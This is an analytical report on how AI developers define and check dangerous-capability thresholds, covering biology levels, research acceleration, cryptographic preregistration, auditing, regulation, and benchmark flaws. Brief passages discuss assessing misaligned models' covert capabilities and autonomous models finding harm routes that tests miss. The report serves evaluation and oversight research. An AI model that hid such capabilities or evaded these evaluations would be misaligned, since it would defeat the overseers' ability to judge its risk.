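Anthropic sorts chemical and biological risks into two levels. CB-1 covers help with making weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had instead defined the levels by who receives the help. The lower level covered people with a basic technical background, and the higher level covered state programmes with expert teams.

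Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

To assess Opus 5.5 against CB-2, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it is the same model as Fable 5.1 with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of certain weaknesses. Opus 5.5 differed from Mythos 5.1 "only modestly" across the tests and hadn't improved on "several" of those weaknesses, which limit its ability to replace scarce human experts.

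This saves Anthropic from repeating the whole argument for every model. But it makes the verdict on Opus 5.5 depend on the earlier verdict, so small gains could add up unnoticed. McCaslin and colleagues warned about this "ratcheting". The word "several" also leaves open the possibility that Opus 5.5 improved on some of the other weaknesses. Anthropic could turn the argument into a criterion by listing the weaknesses and stating in advance how many a model must overcome to reach CB-2.

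### Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. In July 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers and hadn't crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 in that model's September card. Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing researchers, and internal measures didn't show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

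Anthropic added that external testing had produced findings consistent with this. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, using Anthropic's API. It tried to judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but wrote that it didn't intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The test therefore offered some outside evidence about research ability, but didn't independently confirm that the model was below the threshold.

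METR published a much deeper investigation on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

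The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the narrower estimate behind this, that progress on an index of benchmark scores Anthropic uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

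Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably been crossed. The blogger thezvi quotes her view in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the result unsurprising.

The published estimates don't settle the matter. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about

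$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) \approx 1.7$$

times its old level, which is below 2. At the upper end of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.4. Cotra may define the threshold differently or rely on other evidence in the report.

The verdict also depends on whether Anthropic has to show that the acceleration was below 2 or critics have to show that it was above 2. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so neither side could do so. Anthropic's statement that its measures "do not show" a doubling puts the burden on the critics. A rule stating which end of the interval must be above 2, and how long the pace must last to count as "sustained", would have made this a question of measurement.

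The measured acceleration also depends on which models are included. thezvi points out that, looking only at released models, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave an estimate of 1.7, and METR explains that its figure is higher because it added newer models. Part of the difference between September and November may therefore be real change.

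METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. But the pace could also rise further as Anthropic automates more of its research. In polls, employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight because employees answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company.

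Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster. He promises a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands relative to its own policy.

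### Numerical limits at xAI

METR names xAI and a smaller developer, Magic, as the two companies whose policies heavily emphasize quantitative benchmarks. xAI says its framework sets out the quantitative thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. That wording makes them optional, so xAI could fail to meet a numerical threshold without breaking a promise.

A binding limit on a public benchmark would be easier to check than any of the OpenAI or Anthropic thresholds described above. If a developer promised that its models would answer no more than a certain share of a benchmark's questions dishonestly, anyone with access to the model could run the benchmark and compare the result with the limit. However, the developer could train the model on those questions. It might also pick a limit that its current models already meet, so readers would need to know why it chose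 that limit.

### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the eight frameworks that set conditions for halting development. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

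One argument for this condition is that if a careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the most advanced models may end up with companies that take fewer precautions. But the old pledge was easier to check. Outsiders can often find out whether a company has stopped training, but they would struggle to establish whether its lead over a rival is "significant", especially when the most advanced models are unreleased.

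Version 3.0 also changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has reached a threshold. According to Samadi, Anthropic says it can't currently specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold, or exactly which safeguards would then make it safe. Instead, it commits to making a strong argument for safety in each case. The policy requires regular Risk Reports, which describe the threats, the evidence about the model, the safeguards and the risk that remains.

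The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes such an argument in eight claims, including that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can examine each claim and object to the weakest, which they couldn't do with a single score. But the section doesn't specify what result would have shown the claims to be false.

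The blogger thezvi had doubts about Anthropic's process before these reports. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of an earlier model's system card, he agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model but thought the process was "breaking down" and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5. Since Opus 5.5, the dispute over the twofold acceleration has given this criticism some support, as a METR staff member and Anthropic, in its system card, reached different conclusions about the same threshold within six weeks.

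Anthropic is probably right that nobody can choose the decisive tests years ahead. OpenAI has had to retire or replace tests in every category it tracks because models became too capable for them or the tests had faults. But Anthropic could keep the verbal threshold in its policy and publish the tests and cut-off scores for each model shortly before testing it, roughly as METR's template suggests.

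The August Risk Report also records that Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons since the previous report. Listing the changes in a dated document lets people follow them. Readers would still need the date of each change, and the old and new wording side by side, to judge whether any model had come close to the old thresholds.

### The "research intern" and ARC-AGI-3

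Developers also set goals for useful capabilities, where a high score is good news for the company. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That definition doesn't specify how many of the tasks the system must complete or how much help it may have. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, because the definition allows human direction. But a stricter definition, such as "completes 80% of the tasks without help", might have led to a different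 announcement.

OpenAI set the goal beforehand, but to judge whether it was met, readers would also need a list of tasks, dated before the result was known, with a pass mark and a limit on human help. OpenAI can still publish such a list for its next goal, which The Indian Express reports is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028.

An outside organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, owns the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which places models in unfamiliar interactive environments that humans can all solve. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. Astra scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory during long tasks.

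Both scores can be correct because they measure different things. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with software suited to it, which is closer to what a customer might experience. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark is true only of the 99.9% score.

If OpenAI or the foundation had named one harness as decisive before the test, readers would know which score counted. Readers need the date of the harness rules as well as the benchmark's publication date, because the harness can change while the questions stay the same. The foundation did publish both scores on the same day and explain which one it uses for comparisons, so readers don't have to guess how much the harness contributed.

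### How each case meets the four conditions

The first section set out four conditions for judging a claim from a reported result. The table applies them to each case.

| Case | Criterion stated? | Fixed before the result? | Can outsiders recompute it? | Does it bear on the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology | Four numbers, but no rule for combining them | Probably; OpenAI had used the tests before | No; the card gives only scores | Partly; written tests stand in for laboratory work |
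| OpenAI: Critical in biology | Four numbers | Unclear for the three new tests | No; the data are unpublished | Partly; the tasks are indirect |
| OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity | In words | Yes | No; OpenAI withholds the targets | Closely; Astra attacked real software |
| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Not in full; the one threshold mentioned is unpublished | Unclear | No | Partly; the tests cover only some research tasks |
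| Anthropic: CB-2 | In words | Yes, after a recent change | No | Indirectly, through an earlier model |
| Anthropic: twofold acceleration | A number, with vague qualifiers | Yes, after a recent change | No; Anthropic redacted key evidence | Closely |
| xAI: numerical limits | Yes, but optional | Yes, for models tested later | Possibly, on public benchmarks | Depends on the benchmark |
| OpenAI: research intern | In words | The goal was; the measurements are unclear | No; OpenAI measured it | Closely, if the tasks are typical |
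| ARC-AGI-3 | A score, but two harnesses | Unclear for the harness rules | Not fully, but the test's owner ran it | Depends on the harness |

The criteria in the table meet the third condition least well. Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, such as details of unfixed software flaws or tests on biological weapons, but those reasons don't apply to the thresholds. OpenAI could publish its cut-off for the debugging test, and Anthropic could define "sustained", without revealing any test questions.

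Developers' responses also depended on what a threshold would require of them. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on evidence that a strict reader might dispute, and it could still release the model within days because it judged its new safeguards sufficient. Neither company has yet published a case in which a model reached a threshold, the safeguards failed a test with a published pass mark, and the company therefore cancelled the release.

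## How can an outsider tell that the criteria came first?

OpenAI published the thresholds for three of Astra's biology tests in the same document as the scores, so readers can't tell whether it set the thresholds before it saw the scores. A developer could show that its criteria came first by registering them or leaving them with a third party before testing, or by letting an outside evaluator set them and run the test. Two counts suggest that developers and testers rarely give outsiders such proof, but both counts are weaker evidence than they first appear.

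The database field for a preregistration link in *Evaluation Cards* is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This probably reflects how the software works more than what evaluators do. The researchers limited the database to information that usually appears in published reports, and left plans made before a test to separate registration systems. The other field they list at 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, which the software doesn't try to extract. The database has no matching benchmark description for two thirds of the benchmarks.

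The field also describes a benchmark, whereas a plan usually covers one test of particular models. Gringras registered a study that used four benchmarks, but that didn't make the benchmarks preregistered. The 0.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how often evaluators register plans, although someone who looks up a score in this database won't find a registered plan there.

The other count covers Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with firms that test it. The sandbox asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML, a format for registering criteria, read all 29 case studies published from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the rule for passing in only three. One of the three gave a numerical threshold, the 80% mark that auditors of hiring software borrow from US employment regulators.

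PRML's developer hopes to sell services based on the format and so has a commercial interest in finding that criteria are missing. But the AI Verify Foundation, which helps run the sandbox, publishes the case studies online, so anyone can repeat the count. A reader with a looser definition of a rule might find five or six, but would need 12 more to reach a majority.

The sandbox also differs from AI developers' tests of their own models. According to the OECD, it covers applications built on language models but not the models themselves, and it doesn't give regulatory approval. Its latest round of 13 pairs included a hiring assistant and a legal question-answering tool. A company that tests such a product to find faults may not need a pass mark. Even where a case study states its rule, readers don't know whether the testers wrote it before they saw the results.

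### A dated public plan

The simplest way to show that the criteria came first is to publish the plan before the test. Anyone can then read it, object to a lax threshold while there is still time to change it, and compare it with the report. A developer can change the plan or its date on its own website, so a copy in an independent archive is better evidence.

Many AI researchers keep their plans in Git, a system that stores every past version of a file. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers labeled each plan in Git and recorded its hash, a code that changes if the file does. They explained how readers can retrieve the plan and check the hash. This protects against accidental changes, but Git takes its dates from the user's computer, and the user can set them to anything. Outsiders would also need an independent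 party, such as the website that hosts the files, to record when the plan arrived.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, acknowledges that its hashes don't establish whether the researchers wrote the criteria or the results first. The hashes confirm only that the published criteria match the deposited files. To judge the order, readers have to rely on labels and dates that the researchers themselves put in the files. The files also contain dated blocks of results, so the researchers can only have calculated the hash of a complete file after they had those results.

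Publishing a plan in advance could show attackers which weaknesses a developer is testing for, and could let test questions end up in a model's training data. A developer can avoid this by publishing only the plan's hash at first and revealing the plan later.

### A hash with an independent timestamp

PRML shows how this works. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot wants to register its limit of 1 successful attack in 100 attempts.

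1. It writes the criterion into a file with nine fields, including the metric and the threshold. The file has a standard layout, because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. A program calculates the file's SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters. Changing the threshold from 1% to 2% would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.
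3. The developer sends the hash to an independent timestamp authority, which signs it together with the current time. The authority never sees the criterion. The developer can also add the hash to a public log.
4. The developer runs the test.
5. It publishes the file, the signed timestamp and the result. Readers calculate the hash again on their own computers, without having to contact PRML's developer. A checking program reports whether the result passed, whether it failed, or whether someone has tampered with the file.

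If the hashes match, the file existed by the time on the timestamp and has not changed since. A developer that wants to keep the plan secret until after the test should include a long random string in it. Otherwise, an outsider who guessed the rest of the plan could try likely thresholds until one produced the published hash.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) used two kinds of timestamp. One was a signature from a commercial authority. The other recorded the hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, which no one involved in the study controls. An authority responds at once, but readers have to trust its clock and security. Using the ledger takes longer but avoids depending on any one company. When the researchers checked, 71 of their 76 Bitcoin timestamps had reached the ledger.

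Because of that delay, a timestamp can fail to prove that the criteria came first. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers registered a plan for each step of a study of outdated law, internet standards and retracted science. The Bitcoin timestamp came before the first results for four steps, but 5 to 22 minutes after them for three others. Bitcoin's clock can be off by more than an hour, so gaps this short prove little in either direction. According to the researchers' own logs, they wrote those three plans before seeing results, but outsiders have to take the logs on trust. The researchers could have avoided the problem by waiting for the timestamp before starting each step.

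A timestamp also doesn't ensure that anyone follows the plan. The same researchers had planned for a lawyer to review how they classified the severity of errors, but they used two AI systems instead and disclosed the change in a list of deviations.

Readers should also check whether any of the data was visible when the criterion was written. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes how a society of AI agents settled on a rule for judging one of its predictions. The complete rule was on a public ledger 3.4 days before the data used for the verdict, and its hash hadn't changed. But the paper doesn't call the rule preregistered in the strong sense, because the agents had worked out some of its definitions after part of the data was already visible. The same would be true of a safety team that adjusted its threshold after the first 200 of 1,000 attempts and then registered it. The timestamp would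 be genuine, but those 200 attempts could no longer count as an independent test.

### What a valid hash can hide

Because nobody can read a plan from its hash, a developer can register many plans and later reveal only one. Suppose the chatbot's developer registers ten files, with limits of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%. Attackers then succeed in 20 of 1,000 attempts. The developer publishes the file with the limit "fewer than 3%" and never mentions the other nine. The file, the hash and the timestamp would all be valid.

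A public registry can help if it lists every hash under the name of the organization that submitted it. If a developer registered ten plans and published only one, readers would see ten entries and ask for the other nine plans. But the developer could use several names or several timestamp services, so the registry also has to check identities, and readers have to reject plans registered elsewhere.

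*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* proposes a stricter rule for tests of AI research systems. The evaluators agree in advance on the total chance of a false pass they will accept, and every test they start uses up part of it, even if they never finish it. If the chatbot's developer divided a total allowance of 5% equally among five tests, each would have to meet a 99% confidence level. The developer could still run all five, but a test that allows no successes would need 459 attempts instead of 299. The rule works only if someone knows about every test that is started.

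A registered plan also isn't tied to any particular run. Suppose the developer registers the 1% limit, tests the chatbot it intends to release and gets 2%. It could then test a version with a stricter filter, get 0.5% and publish that result with the original plan. It could also run the test before writing the plan. A timestamp wouldn't reveal this, because it only shows that the plan existed by a certain time. As of August 2026, PRML couldn't yet connect a plan to evidence from a run, and its developer was seeking funding for that work and for an independent security review.

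The chatbot's developer could close part of this gap by selecting the test requests at random. It would register a large pool of requests and a rule for picking 473 of them, using a random number that an independent service will publish the next day. Nobody could know which requests the rule would select, so the developer couldn't have finished that exact test before registering the plan. It could still have tried the whole pool privately and chosen a limit it expected to meet, which is the problem of hidden pilot tests that Vaccaro describes.

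Special hardware could show which model the developer tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for AI systems that assess grant applications. The funding agency runs the model in a protected part of a processor. Before the run, the processor measures the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the security settings, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares the signed result with a list of approved versions the agency published earlier.

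In the chatbot's case, this would expose the stricter filter if the filter was part of what the processor measured. The developer could still run the approved version ten times and publish the best result, unless the system also logged every start. Readers would also have to trust the processor's manufacturer and would need evidence that the approved model is the one customers use.

### A plan held by a third party

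Unlike a timestamp authority, an institution that keeps the full plan can read it. It can therefore ask the developer to define a term like "robust", count how many plans the developer has filed, and check the final report against the right one. In STREAM's model answer, the British and American AI institutes play this role.

PRML's developer reports a related objection from a firm that tests AI products. The firm already fixes the criteria with its client before each assessment, so a cryptographic record might add little. That seems right for the client, who agreed to the criteria. Other readers have only the firm's word, and the client pays the firm. A timestamp would take the firm very little effort and would protect it from suspicion that it moved the threshold to please a client.

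The third party also has to be willing to tell the public what it knows. In the Singapore sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation and regulators receive the test results only if a participant asks to share them and the recipients agree, so they can't routinely compare a published case study with the full results.

Governments can keep their criteria secret too. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government has an unpublished framework for judging which leading models companies can release. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued to obtain it, and the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. The government may have fixed its criteria before it tested any model, but outsiders who can't read the criteria can't tell whether a model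 met them.

### Test data that the developer hasn't seen

An evaluator can also keep the test questions secret from the developer. This stops the developer from training the model on the questions or dropping the ones the model gets wrong, but it doesn't prove when anyone chose the threshold.

NIST began a programme of this kind, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute new datasets and learn how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models for testing on the growing collection. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model.

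The voluntary programme starts with models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST will accept only a few outside models at first, and warns that results from the programme's few datasets may not predict performance in real use and that publishing a result doesn't amount to government approval. AITE produces trustworthy scores, but developers and their readers still have to decide what score would be good enough.

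Hidden questions also lose some of their value each time a developer gets a score back. If a developer submits 20 slightly different versions of a model and releases the best one, part of its lead will probably be luck. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so it needs a guarantee that the developer won't keep them.

DualChem, a newer benchmark, applies the same idea to dangerous knowledge. Scale AI, a data company, built it with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI (recently renamed from CAISI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale keeps the data from developers. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best reaching about 67%. The models still answered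 most of the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

Developers can't easily have tuned their models to these questions, but readers can't tell from the 67% alone whether a model is dangerous. If CAISSI published a threshold before the next model comes out, outsiders could have good reason to trust a verdict based on the same questions.

### An evaluator with inside access

An evaluator who both sets the criteria and runs the test knows firsthand which came first. With pre-release access, the evaluator can also check which version of the model it is testing and turn off the safeguards.

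The US government has such access to several companies' models. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that let CAISI test their models before and after release. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

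This is the strongest method for the evaluator, but not necessarily for the public. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where outsiders may never see the criterion or the result. A private evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It would serve readers best if the evaluator registered its own criteria publicly, with a timestamp, and then used its access to run the test. An evaluator can also be tempted to move a threshold, particularly if it wants the developer to invite it back.

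### What auditors would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify the leading AI companies' safety claims, much as accountants verify a company's finances. The paper argues that publishing more won't be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret them.

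Their most relevant proposal is to let auditors choose the metrics and criteria themselves, instead of only checking the company's choices. They also recommend preregistering evaluation protocols. An auditor who could only confirm that Astra scored below OpenAI's thresholds could say little about whether those thresholds were reasonable.

Auditors would see governance records and information about training, and could interview staff. Minutes of the meeting where a company agreed on a threshold, for example, could show whether it had already seen the scores. A company that kept good records could therefore prove that its criteria came first, even if it never registered them.

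Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. The researchers regard this as the best current practice and recommend it for leading AI models in general. At the second level, which they want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The researchers consider the top two levels impossible for now, for technical and organizational reasons. An audit in the near future could therefore make it harder for a company to hide failed tests, but couldn't rule out that it had done so.

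To keep auditors independent, the proposal would have them disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse if those assumptions stopped being true. An audit of the chatbot, for example, should no longer count after the developer replaces the filter.

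Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their methods and scope as problems emerge, but every adjustment made after seeing a result weakens the evidence that the criteria came first. Auditors could therefore report the registered tests separately from anything they added later. A serious problem found in an unplanned test would still be worth reporting, but a pass in one should count for much less.

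Some of the 48 contributors work for organizations that test, audit or insure AI systems, so they could gain business from the proposal. Their cost and feasibility estimates therefore deserve close examination, but this doesn't weaken the argument that companies shouldn't grade their own work.

### What standards and laws ask for

NIST released its draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results. In the draft, NIST also compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. NIST states that the guidance is voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the International Network still cited the draft version in July.

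NIST has since asked for comments on other drafts. In August, ANSI (2026) announced one of them, a framework for testing many kinds of AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, introduces draft guidance on uplift studies, such as Hong and colleagues' biology trial. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the US government now prefers.) NIST will accept comments on it until 22 February. Such guidance could matter more than the benchmark draft for claims about dangerous capabilities.

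The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guidance in July 2026. UK AISI (2026) describes it as the network's first best-practice document. It tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to refer to that purpose in their report. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so an evaluator can follow all of it without deciding what score counts as a pass. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, so it wouldn't apply to the chatbot's refusal test.

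Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must define in advance how they will decide whether each serious risk is acceptable, normally by setting measurable levels of model capability. They give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and later a report on each model, so the office can compare the two. The public may see only a summary. The International Network notes that the code also requires tests to be reproducible and to hold up outside the test conditions.

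California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they make a significant change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

| | Criterion | Number | Date | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's benchmark draft | Recommended | Not required | Recommended before the test | Not required |
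| International Network's guidance | Only the purpose of the test and what it measures | Not required | Before the test | The guidance is for outside evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | Required for each serious risk | Levels must normally be measurable | Companies give their framework to the AI Office | Required, with exceptions |
| California's law | Developers explain how they set thresholds | Not required | Developers publish significant changes within 30 days | Developers disclose whether they used one |

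None of the four sets a threshold itself. That is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but it lets a developer comply with California's law by publishing thresholds that nobody else can apply. California's 30-day rule also allows a developer to change a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards. Readers could still discover this by comparing the dates, which they often can't do now.

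New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which could establish when a developer set its criteria if the auditor checks the dates of the original records. The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it can't require a criterion, a number, a date or an outside check.

Without waiting for any of these rules, a developer could register the criteria for its next model with an independent timestamp, give the full plan to an outside evaluator, and wait for confirmation before starting the test. This would add almost nothing to the cost of the test.

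## Can a criterion be met and the claim still be false?

A developer could register its criterion with an independent timestamp, keep every record, meet the threshold, and still be wrong about its model. The test may measure something other than the claim, or people may have learned to pass it without achieving its purpose. The threshold may be out of date, or the model may be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test for. Registration doesn't prevent these errors, but a registered plan can include steps that make them less likely or easier to find.

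### Tests that measure something else

When a model fails its proxy tasks, evaluators infer that it lacks the dangerous capability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind this inference. Evaluators must have thought of every route to the harm and drawn out the model's best performance. The proxy must also be valid, meaning that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy task. If a model could cause the same harm in another way, failing the proxy doesn't show that it is safe.

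Repeating the test can't make up for an invalid proxy. Suppose a share $v$ of dangerous models can do the proxy task, and each of these succeeds on any one attempt with probability $q$. If safe models always fail, then $n$ failures in a row multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by

$$(1-v) + v(1-q)^n$$

which never falls below $1-v$. If one dangerous model in five would use a route that the proxy misses, even a million failed attempts can't divide the odds by more than five.

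Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, because experts can work out what a human criminal would need. They see no way yet to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no person would consider. Tests meant to give early warning about future models also assume, among other things, that some milder ability always appears before the dangerous one, and early enough for the developer to stop.

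A test can also give wrong results because its scoring is flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of that benchmark, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from open-source software. A model solves a problem if its repair passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it had left out.

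These flaws make models look less capable than they are. The 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, and if nobody could solve them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Suppose a test of a dangerous capability had the same flaws, and the developer's criterion for reporting that a model lacked the capability was a score below 80%. A model that could solve 95% of the sound problems would score about 79% and meet the criterion.

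OpenAI also found a problem that could inflate scores. Every model it examined could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the problem descriptions, which suggests that these were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled information from the software's release notes. Those 31 problems make up about 6% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about the same amount in six months. A developer could have met a criterion of "at least 80%" partly because its model had been trained on the answers.

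Developers can reduce these errors by stating their assumptions in the plan and checking the test items before they run the test. But checking can miss flaws. Three experts reviewed each SWE-bench Verified problem before its release in 2024, and some flawed problems remained. Flawed items are hard to notice while models also fail most of the sound ones, but they account for a growing share of failures as models improve.

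OpenAI had advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best score on the benchmark was 80.3%. By that estimate, a model that solved every sound task would score only about 70%, so it would have to pass some broken tasks to reach 80.3%. A model can pass a broken task if, for example, its tests accept an incomplete repair.

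A plan should specify what to do if someone finds a faulty item after the test. Reviewers who don't know which models passed the item could decide whether to remove it, and the developer could report the score with and without it.

### A waiting-time target in Phoenix

In 2013, the veterans' health system in Phoenix, Arizona, aimed to see more than 40% of new primary care patients within 14 days of the date staff created their appointment. Its director later claimed that it had reached 50%. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) sampled appointments and looked for the earliest sign that each patient had wanted care. The last row of the table comes from the office's interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014).

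| Measure | Reported figure | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | About 16% |
| All primary care patients seen within 7 days, June to August 2013 | 86% | About 59% |
| Average wait of 226 new patients, fiscal year 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |

Phoenix could meet the 14-day target as written because the wait was counted only from when staff created the appointment. One employee objected in an email that "we're making them wait 6-20 weeks to create that appointment." The 86% was wrong mostly because schedulers had recorded the wrong date as the one the patient wanted. Of the 79 employees the inspectors interviewed about scheduling, 30 admitted doing this.

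Managers and doctors had a financial reason to report short waits. The director received a pay rise and an award of $8,495, which the department later took back, and doctors' pay depended partly on a related measure. The first two comparisons also leave out everyone who was still waiting. The inspectors found more than 3,500 veterans who wanted an appointment but weren't on the official waiting list. They also found serious delays in care but couldn't conclude that the delays had caused any deaths.

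Phoenix could have registered this target years earlier and still misled its patients, because the loophole was in the target's definition. A second measure, the number of patients on the waiting list, would have exposed it. In July 2013, an internal ethics review recommended telling all staff that number as well as how short the waits had become. Managers didn't publish the number at the time because some clinics were still introducing the list.

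### Gaming and real improvement

A target can still improve a service even when the service games it. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines a British target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. England published ratings of its ambulance services, and chief executives could lose their jobs over a bad rating. Three English services met the target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it four years later. Wales and Scotland had the same target without the public ratings, and ambulances there still reached fewer than 60% of these calls in time.

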